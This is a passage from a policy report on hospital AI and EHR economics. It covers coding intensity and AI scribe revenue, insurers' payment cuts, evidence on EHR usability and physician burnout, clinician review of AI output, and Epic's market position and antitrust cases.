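Billing can bring in money sooner than reorganizing work can, because it requires only a fuller record. Medicare and many private insurers pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based on the patient's main illness and treatment. If the chart also lists a complication or a second illness, the stay can move to a better-paid tier. Office visits have billing levels from 1 to 5, with higher levels for more complex cases. Coding intensity is how severe or complex patients look on their bills. It can rise because doctors record conditions they used to leave out, or because of upcoding, which means billing for more than the patient's condition supports.

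EHRs make extra diagnoses easier to record, and hospitals have long used EHR prompts to remind doctors to add them, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). Evidence that this raised bills is mostly indirect. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which stays with major complications became more common between 2012 and 2016 without a matching rise in severity, and a finding by federal inspectors that Medicare billing shifted steadily toward higher severity from 2014 to 2019. EHRs were spreading during much of that time, but a national trend cannot show how much they contributed.

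A separate, more direct comparison by Adler-Milstein and Jha in 2014 found no evidence that hospitals were using new EHRs to increase their Medicare payments. Hospitals had billing software and coding staff long before they had full EHRs, so an EHR may have added little at first. However, *Financial Effects of Health Information Technology*, a systematic review, lists better billing among the common sources of financial gain. Providers gained in most of the articles that reported a benefit, and payers gained in a minority. Whether EHRs led to upcoding remains an open question, but coding intensity was rising well before hospitals had ambient scribes, and any estimate of AI's effect has to allow for the earlier rise.

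### What ambient scribes earn

In March 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, found that AI scribes eased burnout but were not yet saving practices money, according to Axios' *Early evidence shows AI scribes reduce burnout, but without financial improvement* (2025). A year later, PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) concluded that providers' use of AI was raising billing intensity and medical spending.

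Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs), the units Medicare uses to set doctors' fees, per week than if they had followed the other doctors' trend. At the 2025 Medicare rate of about $32 per RVU, that is $3,044 over 52 weeks.

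By UCSF's figures, RVUs rose 5.8% and visits 2.8%, so about half of the gain came from more visits and half from billing more per visit. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, which could bias the comparison, although users and non-users had followed similar trends beforehand. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher bills reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

Other estimates vary widely. A *JAMA* study of five medical centers, which Healthcare Dive summarized, linked scribes to 1.7% more visits a week, worth $167 a month per clinician. Citing a report on the products of Suki, a scribe vendor, PHTI describes a health system where the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose after it deployed a scribe, bringing in $1,004 more a month per provider. Wennberg and colleagues quote another vendor's claim of $13,000 a year.

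| Source of estimate | Type of evidence | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* study, via Healthcare Dive | Five centers | $2,004 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | One health system, with a comparison group | $3,044 |
| PHTI, from a report on Suki's products | One health system, before and after | $12,048 |
| Vendor's claim, via Wennberg and colleagues | Marketing | $13,000 |

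Differences in specialty or in private insurers' rates may explain some of the gap. But a before-and-after figure also includes any growth that would have happened without the scribe, so the two lower estimates are a safer guide.

On UCSF's figures, a hospital loses money if it pays more than about $250 a month per doctor for a scribe, and on the five-center figures the limit is $167. Neither limit includes the cost of training and technical support. Some doctors pay nothing, because Doximity now offers a free scribe. Dai and colleagues see this as a sign that basic transcription is becoming a commodity, which pushes vendors to compete on what the software does with the transcript, including coding. Customers are asking for help with coding too. The Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) circulated an article describing an executive who was pleased with her health system's scribe but now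 wanted "coding uplift" from it.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* tracked six large health systems from 2018 to 2024. The share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, according to HLTH (2026). Trilliant thinks the likely reason is fuller documentation within the rules. But the period starts well before AI scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a visit's billing level changed during it, so the scribes' share of the increase is unknown.

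### The insurers' case against hospital coding

Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers have made the strongest accusations about hospital stays. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed the insurers' claims data from April 2022 to March 2025 and singled out the 10% of hospitals where complex stays had increased most.

| Share of stays billed as complex | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
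| Fastest-rising 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Other hospitals | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

The fastest-rising hospitals began below the others and ended 4.4 points above them. Earlier under-recording could explain why they caught up, but it does not readily explain why they passed the rest. The comparison also has weaknesses. Wennberg and colleagues chose the group by the size of its increase, which guaranteed a large one, and they did not know which hospitals used AI. Nearly five of the 13 points came by the third quarter of 2023, which they treat as part of the baseline period before significant AI use.

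At hospitals where diagnoses of anemia from blood loss grew fastest, the share of maternity stays with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Some of the new diagnoses could be real, since mild anemia does not need a transfusion. But when one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an extreme increase, fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. Better documentation can't account for that result, though it comes from one outlier and the insurer had a financial interest in the outcome.

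In September 2026 the insurers' association estimated that increases in coding intensity since 2023 had cost its members $942 million over 2024 and 2025 (Niasse 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). That is less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people its members cover.

Hospitals reject the charge. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an aging population, changed coding rules and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care, and reports that its measure of how sick hospital patients are rose about 5% from 2019 to 2024. The AHA also accuses insurers of upcoding, citing $40 billion in Medicare overpayments to private plans. Coding vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

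In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the insurers' association, points out that an aging population affects all hospitals, so it does not explain why some moved so much faster than others. AI has probably raised hospital bills both by recording conditions that were previously missed and by adding unjustified ones, but no study yet shows how much of the increase comes from each.

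### How insurers have responded

Since October 2025 Cigna has automatically paid many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. The Advisory Board (2026) puts the average difference at about $50 a visit. At that rate, 61 reduced visits a year, a little over one a week, would cancel the UCSF gain. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in claim denials, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began.

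Several insurers have paused or withdrawn similar policies after doctors objected, and lawmakers in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict using AI to make such cuts. PHTI warns that the cuts may fall hardest on providers without AI, who lose revenue even though they never gained any from the technology. These are often small, rural and independent hospitals.

Dai and colleagues expect the gains to erode as insurers audit more claims and cut base rates. If they are right, billing AI reverses the J-curve, with the highest returns at the start. The health system as a whole may save nothing. PHTI found the same problem in prior authorization, in which an insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. AI may make each request cheaper for the hospital to send and for the insurer to review, but people at PHTI's workshop described automated exchanges that multiplied the messages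 per request. PHTI found no evidence that total costs had fallen.

### Which AI uses will pay for themselves first

The forecast below is an inference from this evidence. It covers financial returns to the hospital that buys the tool, and the hospital can gain even when patients and employers pay more.

| Use | Source of the return | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds billable diagnoses | Higher payment per stay | Pays back within a year, then loses much of its gain to insurers by 2029 |
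| Ambient scribes | More visits and higher visit levels | Pay back within a year if the license costs under about $170 a month |
| Prior authorization and appeals | Staff time and fewer denials | Pay back in one to two years |
| Sepsis and other clinical risk scores | Shorter stays, where the payment per stay is fixed | Take three years or more, and pay back mainly where staff redesign care around the score |

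Either of two results by the end of 2028 would count against this prediction. Studies with comparison groups could provide good evidence that clinical risk scores repay their cost sooner than billing software, or AI scribes could still be earning hospitals more than UCSF's $3,044 per doctor per year after insurers reduce payments.

Local validation and monitoring are not in the table because they earn nothing directly. Like training, they are part of the spending at the start of the J-curve, and a hospital has little reason to do that spending when a tool pays back immediately. When a check prevents harm, the savings may go to the patient or the insurer and not to the hospital. Changing how hospitals are paid may not fix this. According to Medical Economics, PHTI warns that even payment tied to performance can fail to reward AI that improves outcomes.

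A hospital could pay for the checks out of the extra revenue from its AI, but the sums are small. If a hospital with 500 doctors gained as much per doctor as UCSF did and set aside a tenth of the gain, it would have about $150,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay one analyst to check every AI tool it runs. That budget would shrink as insurers recovered the gain, but the tools would still need checking.

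## Clinician workload, usability and burnout

The revenue from ambient scribes is modest, and many hospitals buy them instead to reduce the time doctors spend in the EHR. The case for doing so usually includes the claims that EHRs take up a large part of a doctor's day and that they cause burnout. Strong evidence supports the first claim, but the second holds only in a weaker form.

### How researchers measure usability and burnout

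Usability is how easily and effectively people can do their work with a product. The usual measure is the System Usability Scale, ten statements that users rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. The average score across more than 1,300 studies is 68. Google search scores 93 and Microsoft Excel scores 57.

Burnout is a response to prolonged stress at work that combines emotional exhaustion, cynicism toward patients (depersonalization) and a reduced sense of accomplishment. The Maslach Burnout Inventory is a questionnaire about how often people have these feelings. In most surveys of US physicians, a doctor counts as burned out with a score of at least 27 out of 54 for exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalization. The national figures therefore include doctors with only one of these symptoms.

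Burnout matters for patients as well as staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a survey of more than 6,500 physicians in which burned-out doctors were more than twice as likely to report a recent major medical error. The survey can't show whether burnout led to the errors or resulted from them.

### How much time the EHR takes

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016), observers followed 57 physicians in four specialties for a total of 430 hours. The physicians spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on the EHR and desk work, nearly two hours for every hour with patients. The 21 who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night. The practices had volunteered and were high performers, so they may not be typical.

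*Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three years of EHR activity logs for 142 family physicians in one Wisconsin health system and checked them against direct observation. A full-time physician spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday in the EHR, including 1.4 hours outside clinic hours.

| Task in the EHR | Minutes per workday |
|---|---|
| Reading charts and other medical tasks | 114 |
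| Writing notes | 84 |
| Inbox | 84 |
| Entering orders | 43 |
| Billing, logins and administration | 30 |

Fewer than a third of these physicians worked full time, so the researchers scaled the others' hours up.

The Wisconsin result was not unusual. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports nearly six hours of EHR time for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity* (Li, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure of 199 minutes per scheduled day for 218,610 physicians, probably partly because many scheduled days have fewer than eight hours of appointments. According to the federal government's *QuickStats* (2021), 91% of office-based physicians documented care outside office hours in 2019, and a third did so for more than two hours a day.

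These studies measure how long EHR work takes, but none has a comparison group of doctors still on paper, so they can't show how much of that work the EHR added.

### Whether EHRs cause burnout

The most-cited evidence linking EHR usability to burnout comes from a national survey in 2017 and 2018. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2019) report that 870 physicians gave their EHRs an average usability score of 45.9, which would fall in the bottom 9% of scores for products in other industries. Each additional point was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout after adjustment for age, specialty, working hours and nights on call.

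If that association were entirely causal, raising the average EHR to a usability score of 68 would roughly halve the odds of burnout, and the share of burned-out doctors in this sample would fall from 46% to about 30%. But Melnick and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause or direction because they come from a single point in time. Burned-out doctors may judge their software more harshly. Usability also accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in burnout scores.

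Comparing specialties weakens the causal claim further. Emergency physicians rated their EHRs relatively well in the survey, while dermatologists gave some of the lowest scores. But the AMA's *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain* reports that 49.8% of emergency physicians had symptoms of burnout in 2025, compared with 31.5% of dermatologists. Software is probably not the main cause of burnout in emergency medicine.

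The national trend does not follow EHR adoption either. Shanafelt, West and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians*, give the longest series:

| Year | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with at least one symptom | 45.5% | 54.4% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% |

Physician burnout did not consistently rise with EHR adoption. It rose from 2011 to 2014, which is consistent with HITECH's rush to adopt EHRs wearing doctors out, but then fell for six years while more office-based physicians adopted them. It peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, and by 2023 was back at its 2011 level. EHRs could still have kept burnout higher than it would otherwise have been, since physicians' odds of burnout in 2023 were 1.82 times those of other US workers.

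In the AMA's separate survey of health systems, which had nearly 19,000 responses in 2025, burnout fell from 48.2% in 2023 to 43.2% in 2024 and 41.9% in 2025. Ambient scribes spread during those years, but most of the drop came by 2024, when fewer than a third of hospitals used generative AI in their EHRs. Company surveys conflict on what happened next. Becker's ASC's *52% of physicians still feel overworked* (2026) reports that the share of physicians reporting overwork or burnout in Doximity's survey fell from 63% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Vaidya's *A quarter of physicians eye the exit* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain found physician satisfaction at a new low in November 2026, with lack of respect the main reason for wanting to leave.

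EHRs are hard to use compared with other software, and EHR work takes up much of a clinician's day and part of the evening. This work probably also adds to exhaustion. The best evidence for that comes from the randomized trials of scribes described below, because they changed the workload and measured the result. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that EHRs are the main cause of physician burnout.

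### Where the work came from

Arndt and colleagues list payment rules, along with the EHR itself, among several causes of the extra work. Until 2021, Medicare's rate for an office visit depended partly on how much history and examination the note recorded, which gave doctors a reason to write long notes. Medicare then dropped that test, but the notes did not get quicker to write. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) found that 141 primary care physicians in the same health system spent 125 minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours in 2019–20 and 128 in 2022–23.

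Work also shifted from other staff to doctors. A doctor who once asked aloud for an X-ray now had to enter the order. Meaningful use encouraged this by counting the orders that went through computerized order entry, and some health systems went beyond the rules by restricting verbal orders. Quality programs added "hard stops", screens that a clinician must complete before continuing, such as a check of the drug list after a hospital stay.

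Patients' messages were a third source of work. From 2013 to 2016, portal exchanges per patient in the Wisconsin system rose 62%, while office visits stayed level. Most primary care physicians had no time set aside for answering messages. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, requests for medical advice rose 56%, time in the inbox rose 24% and time entering orders rose 59%.

Vendors had limited reason to fix these problems, because hospitals choose and pay for the EHR and clinicians use it. Billing and reporting functions help to win contracts even if they slow doctors down. *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (Gomes and Ratwani, 2019) explains that certification required vendors to run formal usability tests and report the results. However, the rules set no minimum score.

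Doctors at veterans' hospitals, which use an EHR developed in-house, rated its usability 57.5 in Melnick's survey, compared with 47.1 among doctors in private practice and 43.1 among those in academic centers. But only 18 doctors from veterans' hospitals took part, and those hospitals depend much less on billing, so the higher score may have little to do with who designed the software.

### What ambient scribes change

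Ambient scribes draft notes, which take more time than any other single task but have hardly grown since 2019. The growth has been in orders and messages, which scribes mostly don't handle.

In the most informative trial so far, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual note-writing. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla on a 400-point scale. US physicians averaged 262.5 on that scale in 2017–18, according to *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*. Work exhaustion also fell in the trial.

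The effect on time was weaker. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 9.5%, while DAX Copilot made no clear difference. Cheng (2026) also reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout* reports similar results from two other randomized trials. One introduced the scribe to clinicians in stages, in random order, and found less exhaustion and disengagement. The other had clinicians switch between conditions and found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

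Uncontrolled studies report much larger gains. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six health systems, and burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Without a control group, the scribe's effect cannot be separated from enthusiasm for a new tool. Sarraf and Ghasempour (2025) found the same weakness in all six before-and-after studies they reviewed in *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*.

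Pooling the studies doesn't settle the size of the effect. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis in which scribes reduced documentation workload by 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. The 2026 meta-analysis estimates the effect on documentation time at 0.24, with an interval that runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase. For burnout, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall includes no effect.

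Laboratory studies are a poor guide to how much time AI scribes save in practice. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69% cut in documentation time in simulated primary care visits, about seven times the saving with Nabla, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

### Summaries and drafted replies

A trial of AI chart summaries gives some reason for caution about the well-being results. Chin and colleagues assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to Epic's summary tool or usual care for 90 days in early 2026. *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries, and that this share fell by half between the first month and the third. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per chart, yet task load fell by 27.4 points, more than two-thirds as much as with DAX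 Copilot, and burnout scores fell slightly.

A tool that clinicians mostly ignored, and that saved about a second, seems unlikely to have lightened their work that much. The summaries may have helped with the few most complicated charts. But doctors in trials like these know which group they are in, so some of the improvement may come from expecting help, or from seeing an employer try to provide it. The same could be true of the scribe trials. The time measurements, which come from software logs, are less open to this problem and show smaller gains.

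AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar record. In a study at one health system with no comparison group, clinicians used relatively few of the drafts and saved no time, but they reported less workload and exhaustion. By 2022–23, the Wisconsin physicians were spending 71 minutes on the inbox per eight scheduled hours, so a tool that makes the inbox less unpleasant but no faster leaves most of the problem unsolved.

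### Training and nurses

Some of the EHR burden came from poor training, which hospitals could fix without new software. *Acceptability of Health Information Technology by Health Care Professionals* (Isnard-Bagnis, Mouchabac et al., 2025) describes a program at UCHealth in Colorado that taught clinicians to use the EHR efficiently, reorganized each clinic's workflow and built tools for its specialty. Teamwork improved and clinicians reported less burden. When a Toronto team tried a cheaper version, doctors' main requests included more teaching on basics such as finding documents in the EHR.

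Training may matter for scribes too. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that time savings and satisfaction are greatest among heavy users, usually those who use the scribe for at least 60% to 70% of their notes. But doctors who find that a scribe suits their visits will use it more, so training light users to use it more may not produce the same gains.

Evidence on nurses is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout* argues that AI tends to shift work from writing to checking, and possibly from physicians to nurses and assistants, instead of removing it. If a clinic asked its nurses to check AI-drafted replies before a doctor saw them, the doctor's inbox would shrink and the nurses' workload would grow, but a study that surveyed only doctors would record a success. The review offers its argument as a framework to test, but the research that could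 test it largely leaves out nursing assistants and other support staff.

Less paperwork might do little to keep nurses in their jobs. In a national survey of emergency nurses, only 10.6% gave burnout as a reason for leaving. Better pay elsewhere and short staffing ranked higher.

### Human review as a safeguard

Most generative AI in hospitals depends on a clinician to catch its mistakes before signing or sending a draft. EHR alerts are the best-studied software that depends on clinicians' attention in this way, and the results are not encouraging.

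*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many alerts concern interactions that do not matter for the patient. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

The more worrying mistake with AI output is accepting it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

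Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout* cites a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model impaired the diagnostic reasoning of clinicians who knew a good deal about AI. Long use of AI may also erode the skills clinicians need to review its output. In one colonoscopy study, doctors found fewer precancerous growths once they no longer had AI assistance. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills.

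Clinicians ignore correct alerts and accept wrong drafts for the same reason. When most alerts are irrelevant or most drafts are fine, checking the next one rarely reveals a problem, so busy clinicians check less carefully. Higher volume makes this worse. Better models do too, because their errors are rarer and harder to spot.

Time pressure adds to it. A 9.5% cut in the Wisconsin physicians' 128 minutes of note time would save about 12 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or roughly 48 seconds for each of the 15 or so patients they saw. The trial's 9.5% figure already includes any time the doctors spent checking drafts, so a hospital that asked them to spend another 48 seconds on each draft would use up the entire saving.

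Clinicians do not accept all AI output. In the trial of chart summaries, 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations, and most summaries went unread. Ignoring a summary protects patients from its errors, but it also gives up the tool's benefits.

A hospital can use people's attention better by removing the alerts that clinicians nearly always override and showing the rest only to the person who can act on them. It can also pay someone to compare a random sample of the notes drafted by an AI scribe with recordings of the visits. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor has time to check each note properly, and the hospital can estimate from the sample how often the scribe makes errors, which it cannot do from doctors' signatures.

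Reviewing a sample of notes shows roughly how often errors occur, but it leaves most individual errors unidentified and happens after the notes are in use. That may be acceptable for a wrong detail in a note, which a colleague can question later, but not for an AI agent's drug orders, which have to be checked before the dose is given.

### Who gains time and who loses it

Whether doctors keep the time that scribes save depends largely on how many more patients they see. The five-center scribe study found 1.7% more visits a week, and the UCSF study found 2.8%. If EHR work grows in step with visits, those increases would add about 7 and 11 minutes to the Wisconsin physicians' 391 minutes of EHR time per eight scheduled hours. Subtracting them from the 12 minutes saved on notes leaves 1 to 5 minutes, before counting the extra time with patients.

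This rough calculation mixes results from different health systems. It is probably too pessimistic, because some EHR work, such as answering messages, does not rise immediately with visits. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study in which total EHR time fell modestly even though visits rose. Still, the hospital earns money from extra visits but not directly from doctors going home on time. Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reports that some doctors think they should be paid more if AI makes them more efficient.

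The forecast below is an inference from this evidence and runs to the end of 2028.

| Group | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Outpatient doctors who use a scribe for most notes | Save 10 to 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours on notes, and give back at least half of it in extra visits |
| Primary care doctors as a whole | Spend at least as long in the EHR as in 2022–23, because orders and messages absorb the saving |
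| Nurses and medical assistants | See no net saving on average, and lose time where clinics send them AI drafts to check |

The first two rows would be wrong if controlled studies at several health systems found that scribes cut total EHR time by more than 30 minutes per eight scheduled hours without a rise in visits. The row on nurses is the least certain because few studies have measured their time, and scribes built for nursing notes could make it wrong. A further fall in national burnout would not be evidence either way, since burnout has risen and fallen before for reasons unrelated to software.

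The forecast also assumes that a clinician keeps signing each note and reply. AI agents that answered routine messages and renewed prescriptions on their own could save far more time, because that work has grown fastest. Most of the extra time saved would come from dropping the clinician's review.

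## Vendor lock-in and control of the platform

An AI agent that renews prescriptions or answers patients' messages has to read from and write to the EHR. The EHR vendor therefore influences which AI tools a hospital can use, how well they work and what they cost to connect. Epic now supplies the EHR for most US hospital beds. The state of Texas and two smaller companies have sued Epic over how it uses this position, and Reuters reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating.

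### Where lock-in comes from

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because leaving it costs too much. In hospital software it has four sources:

- **Switching cost.** A hospital that changes EHRs pays for new licenses, rebuilds the links to its laboratory and pharmacy, retrains its clinicians and usually sees fewer patients around go-live.
- **Data format.** Each vendor stores records in its own structure. A list of drugs moves fairly easily, but years of notes, templates and custom alerts may not.
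- **Contracts.** Long terms and exit fees delay a departure, and license conditions can limit what outside companies may do with the software.
- **Control over connections.** Outside software reaches an EHR through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another or send data to it. The EHR vendor largely decides what its APIs can do, what they cost and who may use them.

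Control over connections affects even a hospital that has no wish to leave, because it limits what the hospital can add.

If replacing an EHR costs $100 million and the hospital keeps the new one for ten years, switching makes financial sense only if the new system is worth at least $10 million a year more than the old one. The current vendor's system can therefore be worth almost $10 million a year less than a competitor's, and the vendor can still keep the customer.

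The Department of Veterans Affairs is an extreme case. In 2018 it signed a $10 billion contract to replace its in-house EHR with one from Cerner. The Institute for Defense Analyses later estimated the cost at about $50 billion over 28 years. In April 2023, with the new system running at five medical centers, the department stopped adding sites so it could fix problems.

### How concentrated the market has become

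KLAS estimates that in 2025 Epic supplied 43.7% of US acute care hospitals, which held 56.9% of the beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health, which took over Cerner in 2022, had 21.9% of hospitals, and Meditech had 14.7%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. KLAS's figures give a total of about 2,700, of which Epic's share contributes 1,910. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

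The HITECH payment deadline, which CEPR blames for favoring established vendors, explains only part of their advantage. Epic had about 31% of hospitals in 2020, five years after the last date on which most hospitals could start collecting payments. Nearly every hospital already had an EHR by then, so Epic has grown mainly by replacing other vendors' systems. In 2025 Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals. Its losses were heaviest among small health systems, and nearly all the departing hospitals in that group went to Epic.

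Hospitals can leave a vendor, but few do so in any year. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* reports that EHR purchase decisions covered 164 hospitals in 2025 and 272 in 2024. If those hospitals are compared with the 6,561 enrolled in Medicare, a hospital would reconsider its EHR about once every 40 years at the 2025 rate and once every 24 years at the 2024 rate. The counts include hospitals that only moved to a newer product from the same vendor, so even fewer changed vendors.

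A low switching rate does not necessarily mean that customers are content, and many of the Oracle customers KLAS sampled were not. Thirty percent said Oracle was not part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said they might leave or "want to leave but can't". KLAS reports the last two answers together, so the share who feel trapped is unknown.

Epic lost one customer in 2025. Health systems that chose it cited the strength of the platform and easier data exchange with others in their region. Each hospital that joins makes Epic more useful to its neighbors, so a good product can create lock-in without improper conduct.

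Markets elsewhere have not all gone the same way. In KLAS's global report for 2026, vendors that sell across several world regions won only 34% of hospital contracts (Pennic, 2026, *KLAS Releases Global Hospital EHR Market Share 2026 Report*). Most of the rest went to established regional suppliers.

### The ban on information blocking

The 21st Century Cures Act defines information blocking as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or an official exception covers it. The exceptions cover privacy, security and certain fees, among other things. A vendor breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that the practice was likely to interfere. A hospital or doctor breaks it only if they knew that the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere. A vendor may be blocking information if it quotes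 a prohibitive price to connect a rival's product, but not if it refuses a company that has no right to the records.

Surveys suggest that information blocking was common before the ban took effect. In a 2017 study, Julia Adler-Milstein and Eric Pfeifer surveyed leaders of health information exchanges, which pass records between providers. Half said EHR vendors routinely blocked information, and a quarter said hospitals and health systems did. The respondents had a stake and were judging other people's conduct, so the figures reflect suspicion as well as fact. Hospitals have their own motive to block information, since patients can switch to a competitor more easily when their records are easy to transfer.

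The 21st Century Cures Act's ban on information blocking applied from April 2021, but the government could fine vendors, up to $1 million per violation, only from September 2023, nearly seven years after Congress passed the act. By then almost every hospital had long since chosen its EHR. When the health department promised tougher enforcement in September 2025, it had not announced any fines against vendors.

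Rules that followed the Cures Act require certified EHRs to offer a standard API based on FHIR, a common format for health data. An outside AI tool can use that API to read a patient's drugs, results and notes without needing a separate version for each vendor.

### The cases against Epic

Texas sued Epic in December 2025, alleging violations of state antitrust, consumer protection and medical privacy law. According to LegalReader's *Texas Files Lawsuit Accusing WI-Based Epic Systems of Operating Illegal Monopoly* (2025), the complaint alleges that Epic holds customers' data "hostage" if they work with companies it considers competitors. The state also objects to Epic's API prices and its noncompete agreements with employees.

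In a January 2026 filing, Epic denied all the allegations in the Texas attorney general's lawsuit, according to *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic argues that each customer runs its own copy of the software and decides who sees its records. It says its customers exchange more than 725 million records a month, over half of them with hospitals and clinics on other systems. It offers more than 500 APIs free and says over 99% of API transactions in 2025 fell into its three cheapest price tiers.

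The exchange figures are good evidence that hospitals on other systems can get records from Epic hospitals. They are weaker evidence that competing software companies can get what they need, which is continuous access on workable terms rather than one patient's chart. The pricing figure also leaves out companies that found the price too high, because they never connected and so added no transactions to the total.

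The federal case that has gone furthest began in September 2024, when Particle Health sued Epic in New York. Particle supplies medical records to digital health companies and had begun serving insurers. It alleges that Epic blocked access to records to protect its own product for insurers. Epic says it was protecting patients. In March 2024, Epic had complained to Carequality, which runs a national exchange for records, that some Particle customers were obtaining records for purposes unrelated to treatment. In April, Epic cut off requests from some of those customers.

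Carequality partly vindicated Epic by suspending two Particle customers for 12 months for falsely claiming a treatment purpose and putting Particle under a corrective plan. In September 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald called the plan "entirely reasonable" and dismissed five of Particle's nine claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. But she allowed the three monopolization claims to proceed, and for now she has limited the gathering of evidence to whether software for insurers is a separate market. If it is not, those claims could fail.

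Epic may have had both a real privacy concern and a commercial motive, which makes the privacy exception hard to police. Records do get misused. Epic accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic dropped the claims in June 2026. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records.

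CureIS Healthcare, which makes software for managed-care insurers, has also sued Epic, alleging that it restricted data access and interfered with CureIS's customers. The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare Inc vs Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending. The FTC inquiry could reach further than any of these suits. *FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency has asked other health technology companies how Epic grants or withholds access to data. Epic said it does not engage in anticompetitive behavior. Outside AI tools depend on the same access, so a settlement or ruling on the terms of access would affect them too.

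### How the platform shapes the choice of AI

In the 2024 AHA IT survey, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their EHR vendor, 52% used tools from other companies, and 50% built their own. The shares add up to more than 100% because many hospitals used more than one source.

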